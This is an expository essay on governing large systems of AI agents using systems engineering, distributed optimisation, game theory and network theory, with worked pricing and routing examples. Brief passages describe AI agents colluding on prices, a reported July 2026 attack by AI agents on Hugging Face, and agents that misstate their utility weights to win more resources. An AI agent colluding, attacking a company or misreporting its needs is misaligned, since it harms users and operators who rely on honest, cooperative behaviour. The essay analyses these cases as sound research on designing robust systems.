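# Systems engineering, game theory and network theory for governing large systems of AI agents

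## Systems of many AI agents and the assumptions behind classical tools

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that can affect what the others do or know. They may be robots in a warehouse, controllers on a power grid, pricing programs at petrol stations or, increasingly, assistants built on large language models. Whoever governs such a system wants the group to behave well but usually cannot direct each member. Engineers, economists and mathematicians worked on that problem for decades before language models existed. Their tools, chiefly distributed optimisation, game theory, control theory, reliability engineering and network theory, come with proofs that depend on assumptions about the system's parts. Several of those assumptions may not hold for agents built on language models.

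### Agents and why their behaviour varies

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent built on a language model as a loop. The model plans, and surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a search, a payment or an edit to a file. The result then goes back to the model as input for the next round. An operator can run many copies of one specification at once. Each copy counts as a separate agent because it works from its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it has received so far.

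Such an agent is stochastic: the same input can give different outputs, each with some probability. The most obvious cause is sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in a plan can lead to a different action several steps later. An operator can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most probable token. However, models also react to small changes in the wording of a prompt and lose track of a task as the context grows, both of which Reid and colleagues list among the weaknesses of current models. These effects are not strictly random, since the input has changed, but a designer who cannot foresee the exact text an agent will receive has to treat them as random. In a multi-agent system,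 much of that text comes from other agents, so one agent's random draw changes the wording of the next agent's input.

The probabilities themselves also change, in three ways. Training changes the model's parameters, for instance through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Accumulated context changes behaviour without changing the parameters, so an agent with forty pages of messages and saved notes may act differently from a fresh copy. A supplier can also replace the model with a new version, which changes every agent that runs on it at once, sometimes on a date the operator did not choose. Failure rates measured before the replacement apply to the old version.

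### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, criticizes this practice for AI systems in general. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on agents that manage energy use in buildings. The survey sorts the failures that such tests miss by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

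Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In the survey's own experiment, two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in simulated traffic. One had been trained on an American rule of yielding to the right, the other on an Indian rule of yielding to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Forty runs on an old model can't establish a failure rate for today's systems. But this kind of failure doesn't depend on the models being weak, because the two rules conflict and either model might have passed a test on its own country's roads.

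The survey defines conflict broadly, to include cases in which agents with different goals reach an outcome when another choice would have left one of them better off and none worse off. In GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite, agents share a fishing lake, a common pasture or the burden of industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

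Collusion is cooperation between agents that the designer wanted to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. The survey treats these figures as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their prices to collude, although this is inferred from the margins and nobody observed an agreement.

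Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want. They also name seven conditions that make failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback between systems that adapt to one another, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and vulnerability to attack.

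Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the system of interacting agents, since its failures do not break down into faults of individual members. They also point out a difference from human organisations: when an operator starts a thousand agents from one specification, they all share any flaw in it, whereas a thousand employees tend to make different mistakes.

### Systems whose parts have separate owners

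Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and managing an engineered system as a whole, over its full life. Systems engineers write down requirements (what the system must do), specify interfaces (what passes between the parts, and in what form) and carry out verification (checks that the finished system meets the requirements).

All this is easiest when one organisation controls everything, but often none does. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, gives the international standard's definition of a "system of systems" as a set of systems that interact to provide a capability that none of them could provide alone. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposes two tests. The parts must be able to do useful work when separated, and they must actually be managed separately, at least partly for their own purposes.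 By these tests, an air defence network with no single commanding authority is a system of systems, but a missile is not, however complex it is.

By the same tests, buyer and seller agents from different companies that interact on a marketplace form a system of systems, but a coding assistant that starts its own helper agents does not. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents, with coding tools the main exception. But agents working for different people in one firm could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code without anyone planning it.

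Separate ownership makes every step harder. Each owner has its own requirements, which may not fit those of the whole system. Each also changes its part on its own schedule. According to SEBoK, this makes conventional end-to-end testing difficult if not impossible, and repeating the tests after every change is too expensive. Often the only good way to measure performance is with data from actual operation, or with modelling and simulation.

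SEBoK classifies systems by how much authority remains at the centre. In a directed system, the parts normally serve a purpose set by a central manager. An acknowledged system also has a manager, but the owners of the parts keep their own budgets and goals, and changes need their agreement. In a collaborative system, the main participants jointly set and enforce standards. A virtual system has no central authority or agreed purpose.

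Where authority is weak, a system depends mainly on the interfaces between its parts. Maier's classic case is the decentralised Internet, in which no single controller sees everything and decides for every part. Each router builds its own estimate of the state of the network from messages exchanged with other routers. These estimates may be incomplete or disagree, but forwarding still works acceptably because the routers follow common protocols. The telephone network of the 1990s, which was centrally controlled, could guarantee the quality of a call, while the Internet could not. Decentralisation did not protect the Internet from collapse either. Its protocols assumed that routers would behave well, and engineers had to choose parameters carefully to keep the network running. Maier attributes many of the problems in such projects to developers who overestimate their control over the parts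 and so never provide a mechanism that would work without it.

### The tools and the designer's levers

Systems engineers used both agents and networks well before language-model agents existed. *Multi-Agent Systems and Complex Networks* (Herrera, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, 2020) reviews how they combined the two. The network's nodes represent components, and its links represent whatever passes between them. An agent at a node makes local decisions and communicates along the links. In one design for electricity markets, agents use an auction to match many producers with many consumers. A scheme for automated highways divides supervision into four layers, two at the roadside and two in the vehicle. The review also covers cases from factories, water networks, and oil and gas production.

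Some of these designs are hierarchies, which adapt poorly to disturbances. Others have agents of equal rank, which decide locally but lack a view of the whole system and so can miss the best overall result. "Holonic" designs mix the two, with units that react on their own under a central coordinator. As Herrera and colleagues describe it, the approach relies on agents that each obey simple rules; they list agents that learn by teaching one another as a topic for future research. An engineer who writes an agent's rules knows how it will respond, but nobody writes a language model's rules in that way.

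The classical tools address different problems. Distributed optimisation finds a good joint decision when each agent holds only part of the data and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks* (2026) describes game theory as the study of rational decision-makers whose behaviour affects one another while each tries to maximise its own payoff. Mechanism design works backwards from a wanted outcome, choosing rules and payments that lead self-interested agents to produce it. Control theory keeps a changing system near a target through feedback, which means measuring the gap and correcting it. Reliability engineering calculates how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail and how they fit together. Network theory relates the pattern of connections, or topology, to what spreads along it and what breaks when a part drops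 out.

Scale affects the choice among these tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* suggests game theory for a few agents with much at stake in each interaction, and complex systems theory for very many interactions that may each matter little. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* warns that versions of multi-agent theory rebuilt from scratch lack the earlier results on incentives and theorems on what no mechanism can achieve, which took thirty years to obtain.

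A designer, meaning anyone who can set rules, prices, connections or component standards for a system, has five levers:

- objectives and payments, such as a charge for using a shared server;
- rules of interaction, such as who may bid, in what order, and which messages are binding;
- connections, which the designer can add, limit or cut;
- component standards, such as a minimum score in tests, or a ban on filling every checking role with the same model;
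- monitoring, which shows when one of the other levers needs to move.

A company that runs every agent has all the means of controlling them. A regulator may have only standards, reporting duties and fines. A platform has more means of control than a regulator but fewer than the company.

### Five assumptions

The guarantees behind these levers depend on five assumptions, in different combinations:

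- Fixed objectives: each agent pursues a goal that someone can write down and that does not shift with wording or context.
- Predictable response: agents react to rules, prices and messages as the mathematical model predicts.
- Stationarity: the probabilities that describe an agent's behaviour stay the same over time.
- Independence: one agent's random errors carry no information about another's.
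- Known connections: the map of who can influence whom is complete and does not change.

In the table, "yes" means that a tool's standard results need the assumption, and "in part" means that only some of them need it or that a weaker form is enough.

| Tool | Fixed objectives | Predictable response | Stationarity | Independence | Known connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed optimisation | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | In part |
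| Game theory and mechanism design | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | In part |
| Control theory | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Reliability engineering | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network theory | No | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |

The value of adding more checkers can depend heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three agents check the same document and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given error once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three run on one model and share all its blind spots, they all miss the same one error in ten, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

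A map of the connections between agents can be wrong without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can read and write. A map that shows only the official message routes leaves out such links.

The stationarity assumption is even harder to defend. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, note that an AI agent inside a control loop may retune the controller, switch strategies, call outside tools, rearrange the decision structure, or even change the objective while the system is running. They define five levels of agency, from fixed control laws up to agents that assemble both the structure and the objectives at run time. More agency adds sources of instability, including switching and delays caused by the agent's own decisions. Textbook stability results apply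 most directly at the lowest level. *Networked AI* (2026) does not assume stationarity and models a network of agents in a changing environment. The resulting problem cannot be solved directly because the agents are too numerous and too different.

Game theory has a comparable weakness. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that the traditional theory depends on detailed assumptions about other players and can be sensitive to changes, and sets out to measure how much damage results when players plan with a wrong model of the game. The effect of wrong assumptions is worth examining for every row of the table. A tool may keep working after one of its assumptions fails, but the proof no longer covers it, so a designer needs another kind of evidence that it works.

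### What theorems, experiments and field records can show

A theorem applies to every system that meets its conditions, including systems no one has built yet, and some theorems prove that no rule of a given kind can succeed. But a theorem cannot establish whether a particular set of agents meets its conditions.

In an experiment, a researcher can run the same agents under two payment rules, often enough to average out random variation, and attribute the difference in outcome to the rule. The finding holds for the models, prompts and group sizes tested, but may not hold for a new model version. Experiments also raise the problem of validity, which *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains as whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure. For example, an agent's restraint in a simulated fishing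 task may be poor evidence that it would show restraint with a real budget.

Field records come from deployments with real stakes, real users and sometimes real attackers, but they rarely include a comparison case, and the logs may be partial or held by the company at fault. The July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, left an unusually complete record. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) points out that both the operator of the agents and an independent reviewer with access to the transcripts documented it. However complete, a record of one incident proves only that such a failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, an analyst would also need a count of comparable deployments in which nothing went wrong, which incident reports do not provide.

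## Distributed optimisation among agents that follow a common rule

Suppose several agents share a pool of computing capacity, and each gets some value from its portion. The designer wants the split with the highest total value, but no single party knows every agent's needs. Distributed optimisation therefore leaves most of the calculation to the agents. It assumes that they all follow a common rule, even if some could gain by breaking it.

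### Splitting one problem with a price

The best-studied version comes from communication networks, where many senders share the same links. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed rules by which senders could adjust their own rates and still reach the best outcome for the whole network. Engineers now call the underlying problem network utility maximisation. Agent i takes xᵢ units of a resource and gets utility Uᵢ(xᵢ), a number for how much that amount is worth to it. With one resource of capacity C, the problem is:

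maximise U₁(x₁) + U₂(x₂) + … + Uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ C

Without the capacity limit, each agent could maximise its own term and ignore the rest. Dual decomposition removes the limit and charges a price p for each unit instead. The new objective, called the Lagrangian, is total utility minus the price times any excess over capacity:

L = ΣUᵢ(xᵢ) − p(Σxᵢ − C) = Σ[Uᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ] + p·C

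In the second form, each square bracket contains only one agent's quantity, so an agent that knows the price can choose its best xᵢ on its own. If each extra unit is worth less to it than the last, it takes units until the value of one more falls to the price.

It remains to find the right price. Let D(p) be the largest value L can reach at price p. For any price of zero or more, D(p) is at least as large as the best achievable total utility, because an allocation within capacity makes the term −p(Σxᵢ − C) zero or positive. The dual problem is to find the price that makes D as small as possible. When the utilities are concave (diminishing returns), the smallest D equals the best total utility, and what the agents choose at that price is the best allocation. The slope of D is capacity minus total demand, so moving downhill gives this rule, with the price never allowed below zero:

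new price = old price + step × (total demand − capacity)

*Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) points out that this is the law of supply and demand. Setting the price requires only the total demand for the resource, and each agent needs to know only the price. In a network, each link updates its own price, and each agent responds to the sum of the prices along its path. Internet congestion control is a working example of this method. *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control* (Low, 2017) proves that the equilibrium of the networks it models is the unique solution of a utility maximisation problem.

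A designer who writes the utility functions also decides who gets what. Low and Lapsley prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable choice of utilities can produce almost any allocation that uses the capacity fully. The method finds the best allocation for the utilities it is given, but someone still has to justify the choice of utilities.

### A shared-capacity example

Two agents share 10 units. The first values x units at ln(x) and the second at 3 ln(x). Their marginal values are 1/x and 3/x, so at price p they ask for 1/p and 3/p units. Total demand is 4/p, which equals 10 when p = 0.4. The first agent then takes 2.5 units and the second takes 7.5.

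Whether the price reaches 0.4 depends on the step. Near that point, total demand falls by about 4/p², or 25 units, per unit rise in price. If the price is off by a small amount e, one update changes the error to (1 − 25 × step) × e. The error shrinks only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so the step must be below 0.08.

Doubling the system to two agents of each kind and 20 units leaves the right price at 0.4 and each agent's amount unchanged. But total demand responds twice as strongly, at 50 units per unit of price, so the limit on the step falls to 0.04. The table shows both systems starting from a price of 0.41 with a step of 0.06.

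| Round | Price, two agents | Demand (capacity 10) | Price, four agents | Demand (capacity 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 9.8 | 0.410 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 10.1 | 0.381 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 0.402 | 9.9 | 0.441 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 10.0 | 0.329 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 10.0 | 0.589 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 10.0 | 0.204 | 39.2 |

The error halves each round in the small system but roughly doubles in the large one, where the agents are requesting almost twice the capacity by round 5. All four agents follow the rule perfectly, and each would have passed any test in the smaller system. An operator who tunes a price rule in a pilot and then scales up can cause this failure without changing any of the agents.

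The stability limit depends on how sharply total demand reacts to the price, not directly on the number of agents. If four agents shared the original 10 units, the price would rise to 0.8, where their demand is less sensitive, and the limit would rise to 0.16. A designer can correct for this sensitivity. Athuraliya and Low, in *Optimization Flow Control with Newton-like Algorithm*, scale each link's step using an estimate of it, which the link computes from information it already receives, and prove that the scaled version converges. With logarithmic utilities, the sensitivity is total demand divided by price, and dividing the step by that ratio gives both systems in the table the same stability limit.

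### Convexity, step size and delay in the proof

The dual problem is convex whatever the utilities are, so the price can't get stuck at a local minimum of D that isn't the global one. But the convergence proof also needs the utilities to be strictly concave, so that each agent has exactly one best response to any price and that response changes continuously with the price. Without concave utilities, there may be no price that works. Suppose two agents each have a job that, like many computing jobs, needs a whole block of resources. Each job is worth 6 if it gets 6 units and nothing if it gets fewer. At any price below 1, the agents together ask for 12 units, more than the 10 available, and at any price above 1, neither asks for anything. The best outcome is to run one job, but a single price for both agents can't determine which.

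The step has to be small relative to the curvature of D. Suppose the slope of D changes by at most K for each unit of change in price. Low derives the inequality on which the proof turns:

D(new price) ≤ D(old price) − (1/step − K/2) × (change in price)²

If the step is below 2/K, the bracket is positive, so D falls every round until the price stops moving. If D also curves by at least some minimum amount everywhere, a small enough step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor each round. Kelly and colleagues' proof similarly uses the network's overall objective as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction along every path until the system comes to rest.

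Low and Lapsley bound K by multiplying three numbers: the number of links on the longest path, the number of agents on the busiest link, and the greatest sensitivity of any one agent's demand to price. In the two-agent example, if no agent may ask for more than 10 units, these numbers are 1, 2 and 100, so K is 200 and the guaranteed step is 0.01. This is one eighth of the 0.08 found above because it covers any starting price, whereas 0.08 ensures stability only near the right price. With four agents, each still capped at 10 units, the guaranteed step also halves, to 0.005.

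Delay shrinks the safe step further. If the price responds to demand from one round earlier, the local limit in the two-agent example falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and with a delay of two rounds it is about 0.025. The price keeps rising after demand has fallen because each update still uses the earlier, higher demand. Low and Lapsley extended their theorem to agents and links that update at different times and use old information, provided that the gaps between updates and the delays are bounded and the step is small enough.

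Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, corrected an error in their proof, and the theorem still holds. In the corrected version, 1/step must exceed A₁ + 2A₂t₀, where t₀ is the longest delay and A₁ and A₂ are constants of the network. A designer can't compute a safe step from this result without a value for t₀, and may not have one if an agent sometimes waits hours for a person's approval.

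Giving agents more to decide can also make a system oscillate. Mallada and Paganini, in *Stability of node-based multipath routing and dual congestion control*, studied networks in which routers also choose how to split traffic between routes. If the routers shift traffic by following the price gradient, the system has the correct equilibrium but may oscillate around it. The same could happen when agents choose which server to use as well as how much to request.

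All these proofs assume a fixed problem. Low and Lapsley expected the method to track slow changes, and they tested this with a prototype on two personal computers. Three data sources started 40 seconds apart, and after each start the measured rates and prices moved close to the new theoretical optimum. When they doubled one source's weight, it received twice as much bandwidth as each of the others. The test was tiny and its programs computed their responses from a formula, so it supports the mathematics but tells us little about agents that choose their responses in some other way.

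### Random errors average out, but bias does not

An agent built on a language model may ask for 2.3 units at a given price one time and 2.8 the next. Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded in 1951, covers this case. They wanted to find the point where an unknown function crosses a target value, given only noisy measurements of the function. The pricing problem has the same form, since the designer seeks the price at which noisy demand equals capacity.

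Their solution is to shrink the step over time. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the price can move any distance, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, multiplied by any positive constant, satisfy both conditions. The price then converges to the right value if the noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, demand falls steadily as the price rises, and some technical conditions hold.

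With a constant step, the price never settles. Suppose total demand in the two-agent example varies randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A step of 0.02 leaves the price scattered around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.023. A step of 0.005 cuts this to about 0.010, but the price then takes roughly five times as many rounds to recover from a disturbance. Shrinking steps remove the scatter entirely, but after enough rounds the price can barely move. If a supplier then replaces the model, the price will adjust to the new agents very slowly. A designer who expects changes therefore has to keep a constant step and accept some scatter.

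Biased requests cause a different problem. Suppose agents pad their requests to be safe and ask for 1 unit more in total than they will use. The price settles at about 0.444, where true demand plus 1 equals 10, and 1 unit stays idle indefinitely. No choice of step fixes this, because the calculation still converges, but to the wrong price. The designer has to find the bias by comparing requests with actual use.

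Errors that agents share fall between the two. If 100 agents have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the error in total demand has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If all 100 run on one model and make the same error at the same moment, the standard deviation is 10 units. Robbins and Monro's result can still hold, since it requires the total error to average zero over time but does not require the agents to be independent. However, the scatter at any constant step is ten times larger, and a swing that size may move the price far outside the region where the stability calculation applies.

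### Working without a central price, and consensus algorithms

The price rule needs someone to add up demand. Where nobody can, agents can estimate the total with a consensus algorithm. Each agent starts with its own number, such as its current demand, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. If the network is connected and the weights are balanced, so that averaging never changes the overall sum, every agent's number converges to the group average. Each agent can then multiply that average by the number of agents to get total demand, and update its own copy of the price. Convergence is much slower in a long chain of agents than in a densely connected group. The method also depends on every agent taking part honestly, because one agent that keeps broadcasting the same number will eventually pull all the others to it.

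The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each agent a local copy of any shared quantity and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the disagreement between copies. The agents solve their own problems, a second step reconciles the copies, and a third updates the multipliers to discourage any remaining disagreement. For convex problems in the standard two-part form, ADMM converges with any positive penalty weight, so the designer no longer has to find a safe step size. However, a poorly chosen weight can make it slow, and each agent must solve a harder problem in every round.

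These methods differ considerably in speed. *A Simple Parallel Algorithm with an O(1/T) Convergence Rate* presents a method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, compared with 1/√t for the best known guarantee on one standard form of the price method. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds with the new method and a hundred times as many with that form of the price method. The new method also handles nonlinear constraints, which ADMM cannot. Like the price method, it runs in parallel when the objective and constraints separate into one piece per agent, but someone must still write those pieces down for the theory to apply.

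### Goals that exist only in words

An operator who tells an agent to "finish the analysis quickly without wasting compute" implies some willingness to trade speed against compute, but does not specify a utility function. Similarly, *Networked AI* formally describes an agent by its inputs, outputs, parameters and update mechanism, and gives the group's aim as "functional consensus" and stability. This description includes no equivalent of Uᵢ, so there is no sum of utilities to divide among the agents.

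The designer could try to measure an agent's demand by offering it different prices and recording what it asks for. If demand reliably falls as the price rises, the price rule can still keep total use near capacity, because Robbins and Monro's method does not need a formula for the function. The measurements would also give a rough limit on the step size, although rewording the agent's instruction might change the demand curve.

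The claim that the allocation is the best one no longer holds at all. Suppose the first agent in the example ignores the price and always takes 5 units. The price rises to 0.6, the second agent also takes 5, and demand equals capacity as before. Total utility falls from 6.96 to 6.44, but an operator can calculate that loss only by knowing both utility functions. When agents' goals are stated in words rather than as utility functions, a system whose demand equals its capacity may still be dividing that capacity badly, and its logs of price and demand would look normal.

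One option is to put a conventional program between the language model and the market. The program requests capacity according to a fixed formula, and the model works with the share it receives. The theorem then holds again for the allocation. However, the formula is the designer's guess at how much the task matters, and the agent can't correct it when a task turns out to be more urgent than expected. Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications*, prefer methods based on learning and language models for changing environments, because older methods rely on strategies and assumptions fixed in advance. Their point about adaptability is reasonable, but calculating a safe step depends on fixed assumptions.

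### Agents that misstate what they want

So far every agent has responded to the price according to its true utility. Suppose the first agent acts as though its weight were 1.2 instead of 1. Total demand becomes 4.2/p and the price settles at 0.42. The first agent takes 2.86 units instead of 2.5, and the second drops from 7.5 to 7.14. Demand again equals capacity. Nobody can tell from the price that the first agent is misrepresenting its weight, because the price would also be 0.42 if that weight really were 1.2, or if the second agent's were 3.2.

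Whether the agent gains from exaggerating depends on whether the price is a real charge or only a control signal, and Low and Lapsley note that it may be either. If it is a signal, the first agent gains about 0.13 in utility and the second loses about 0.15, so the total falls slightly. The gain also gives the second agent a reason to exaggerate in return. If the price is a real charge, measured in the same units as utility, exaggerating raises the first agent's payments by more than the extra units are worth to it. Its best policy is then to understate its weight. By acting as though its weight were about 0.79, it takes only 2.09 units, but it pushes the price down to 0.38 and saves more in payments than it loses in value.

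An agent among thousands barely affects the price, so if it actually has to pay the charge, it has little to gain from understating its demand. But a thousand copies of one agent under one owner can move the price together. *Tariffs and Traffic*, an essay on charging for network use, anticipated that intelligent end-systems acting for users would blur the line between engineering and economics. Once agents choose their reports for their own advantage, the designer needs payments that reward truthful reports, and has to predict how agents will behave when each is reacting to the others.

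## Equilibrium, lost efficiency and the design of incentives

When agents pursue their own interests instead of following a common rule, game theory's standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for the group. A game with only two choices can show how much the group loses and what a designer can do about it.

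### Two services and a charge

Suppose many agents each have one job to run, on either service A or service B. Service A always takes 1 hour. Service B takes x hours when a share x of the agents use it, so it takes 15 minutes with a quarter of them and an hour with all of them. No single agent noticeably changes how long B takes.

B is faster than A as long as anyone is still on A, so agents keep moving to B. At equilibrium all of them use B and wait 1 hour. If a fraction x of the agents use B, the average wait is x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours, which is lowest at x = 0.5. Half the agents then wait 0.5 hours and the other half wait 1 hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost, which here is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

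The waste arises because an agent that joins B slows down everyone already there and has no incentive to avoid doing so. At the best split, each agent that joins adds a total of 0.5 hours to the others' waits. If the designer charges each user of B an amount worth 0.5 hours, agents compare x + 0.5 with 1 and stop moving to B when half of them are there. The average wait falls to 0.75 hours. But each agent on B still bears the equivalent of one hour, half in waiting and half in the charge, so nobody is better off until the designer returns the money. An equal refund to every agent is worth 0.25 hours and lowers each agent's total to 0.75 hours.

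For crowds of small agents and delays that rise linearly with load, the worst possible ratio is 4/3, however large the network of services. The ratio can be higher when delays rise sharply near full capacity. If B took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still use it at equilibrium and wait an hour, but the best split would average only 0.28 hours, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. Many real servers slow down in roughly this way, so a designer shouldn't assume that selfish choice adds at most a third to the average delay.

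The two-service game is also a potential game, meaning that one function, here x²/2 + (1 − x), tracks every agent's incentive to switch. An agent that moves from A to B changes its own wait by x − 1, and the function changes at the same rate. So any switch that shortens an agent's wait also lowers the function. A finite number of agents can produce only finitely many outcomes, so if agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

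The potential differs from the total wait. If everyone starts on A, the average wait falls from 1 hour to 0.75 as the first half move to B, then climbs back to 1 as the rest follow. Each later switch still helps the agent that makes it, so an operator who checked each agent's switch separately would see only improvements. The charge adds 0.5x to the potential and moves its lowest point to x = 0.5, where the total wait is also lowest.

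### Random choices, and copies that choose alike

Agents built on language models won't always pick the cheaper service. A common model of imperfect choice, the logit rule, makes the probability of choosing a service proportional to e^(−cost/noise). With very little noise the agent nearly always takes the cheaper option, and with a great deal it tosses a coin. At a noise level of 0.5 hours and no charge, the share on B must satisfy:

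x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − x)/0.5))

The solution is about 66%, and the average wait is 0.78 hours. Random errors have removed about nine tenths of the waste.

This depends on a coincidence, because noise pushes any choice between two options towards an even split, and here the best split is even. Suppose B were slower and took 4x hours. At equilibrium, a quarter of the agents would use B and the average would be 1 hour. The best split would put one eighth of them on B, for an average of 0.94 hours. With the same noise, 34% would use B and the average would rise to 1.11 hours, worse than at equilibrium.

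Noise also changes the right charge. For the slower B, a charge of 0.5 restores the best split when agents respond exactly. With noisy agents, the same charge leaves 26% on B and an average of 1.01 hours, and the designer would need a charge of about 1.47 to reduce the share on B to one eighth. The textbook formula assumes that agents respond predictably, so in this case it gives only about a third of the charge needed.

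So far each agent's random choice has been independent of the others', which is why the share on B equals each agent's probability of choosing it. Now suppose the agents in the original game are copies of one model that all go to A or all go to B, with even odds. Each copy's own odds are ideal, but everyone waits an hour either way, so the average is 1 hour again. Testing one copy at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. A charge wouldn't fix it either, because it would change the odds but the copies would still all choose alike. Reliability engineers call the equivalent problem with faults common-cause failure. The designer has to make the copies differ, for example with a separate random draw for each one or a rule that sends odd-numbered jobs to A.

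This pattern is not an equilibrium, because an agent that always chose B would wait almost no time when the copies were on A and an hour when they were on B, for an average of half an hour. Price-of-anarchy bounds assume that no agent can gain by switching like this, so they do not apply to the copies. The ratio is still 4/3 in the original game, but it is higher with the slower B. Copies that go to B together one time in eight, again the ideal odds, average 1.375 hours, which is 1.47 times the best average and above the 4/3 limit for every equilibrium of such a game.

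### Efficiency bounds for agents that never settle

Agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium because there are several and they have not agreed on which to play, because finding one takes too much computation, or because the game has none without randomised strategies. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that many efficiency bounds still hold in these cases, because their proofs barely use the assumption that agents are at equilibrium.

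His argument compares an actual outcome s with the best outcome s*. Imagine that each agent in turn, acting alone, switches to the part it plays in s*, while all the others keep doing what they do in s. Add up the costs the agents would pay in these imagined switches. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes:

sum of the switching agents' costs ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s)

where C is total cost. In words, no agent's costs depend too heavily on what the others do. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching alone, so the actual total C(s) is no greater than the sum on the left. It follows that C(s) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s), and rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*), provided that μ is below 1.

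*Learning in Games* (2016) lists λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 for crowds of small agents with straight-line delays, which gives a bound of 4/3. In the two-service game, if a share x uses B now and a share y uses it in the best outcome, the inequality for B reduces to xy ≤ y² + x²/4. This always holds, because the right side minus the left is (x/2 − y)².

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to say that agents do not gain from one particular switch. Low regret also guarantees this on average, so it can replace that assumption. An agent's regret is how much worse it did than if it had played its single best fixed action throughout, with the other agents' actions unchanged. Roughgarden proved that if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero over time, the average total cost is, in the limit, at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee vanishing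 regret, but the theorem holds however agents achieve it.

The bound can hold even if the agents' choices never settle. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four agents choose among six resources numbered 0 to 5, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its resource. In the best outcome, every agent has its own resource and a cost of 1. Instead, the agents keep cycling through arrangements that use only the even-numbered or only the odd-numbered resources, with two agents sharing one resource and the other two alone. Their average cost is 1.5. No agent would have done better by staying on one resource throughout, so everyone's regret is zero.

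The agents' choices in that example are also correlated and the theorem still applies, so correlation alone does not put the copies outside the bound. They fall outside it because each would gain by sticking to one service. This would be visible in a log that records the wait at both services.

Roughgarden's inequality also covers regret that does not vanish. For the two-service game it becomes:

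average wait ≤ 4/3 × (best average wait + average regret)

The noisy agents in the original game have a regret of about 0.11 hours, since always choosing B would have taken 0.66 hours instead of 0.78. The copies have a regret of 0.5. A designer can monitor regret in both cases without knowing how the agents decide. High regret doesn't prove that the system is inefficient, as the noisy agents show, but it does mean that the 4/3 guarantee no longer applies.

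With a limited number of agents, each large enough to slow the others, the general guarantee for straight-line delays weakens from 4/3 to 5/2. Where agents only choose among parallel services, 4/3 still holds for equilibria without randomised strategies. Roughgarden points out that this result has no smoothness proof, so it does not carry over to agents that are still learning. Some games have no smoothness bound at all, which is a serious gap for systems in which agents pick their own partners. If one agent in such a system switches to its ideal links while the others keep their present ones, the network may split into separate pieces, making the cost infinite.

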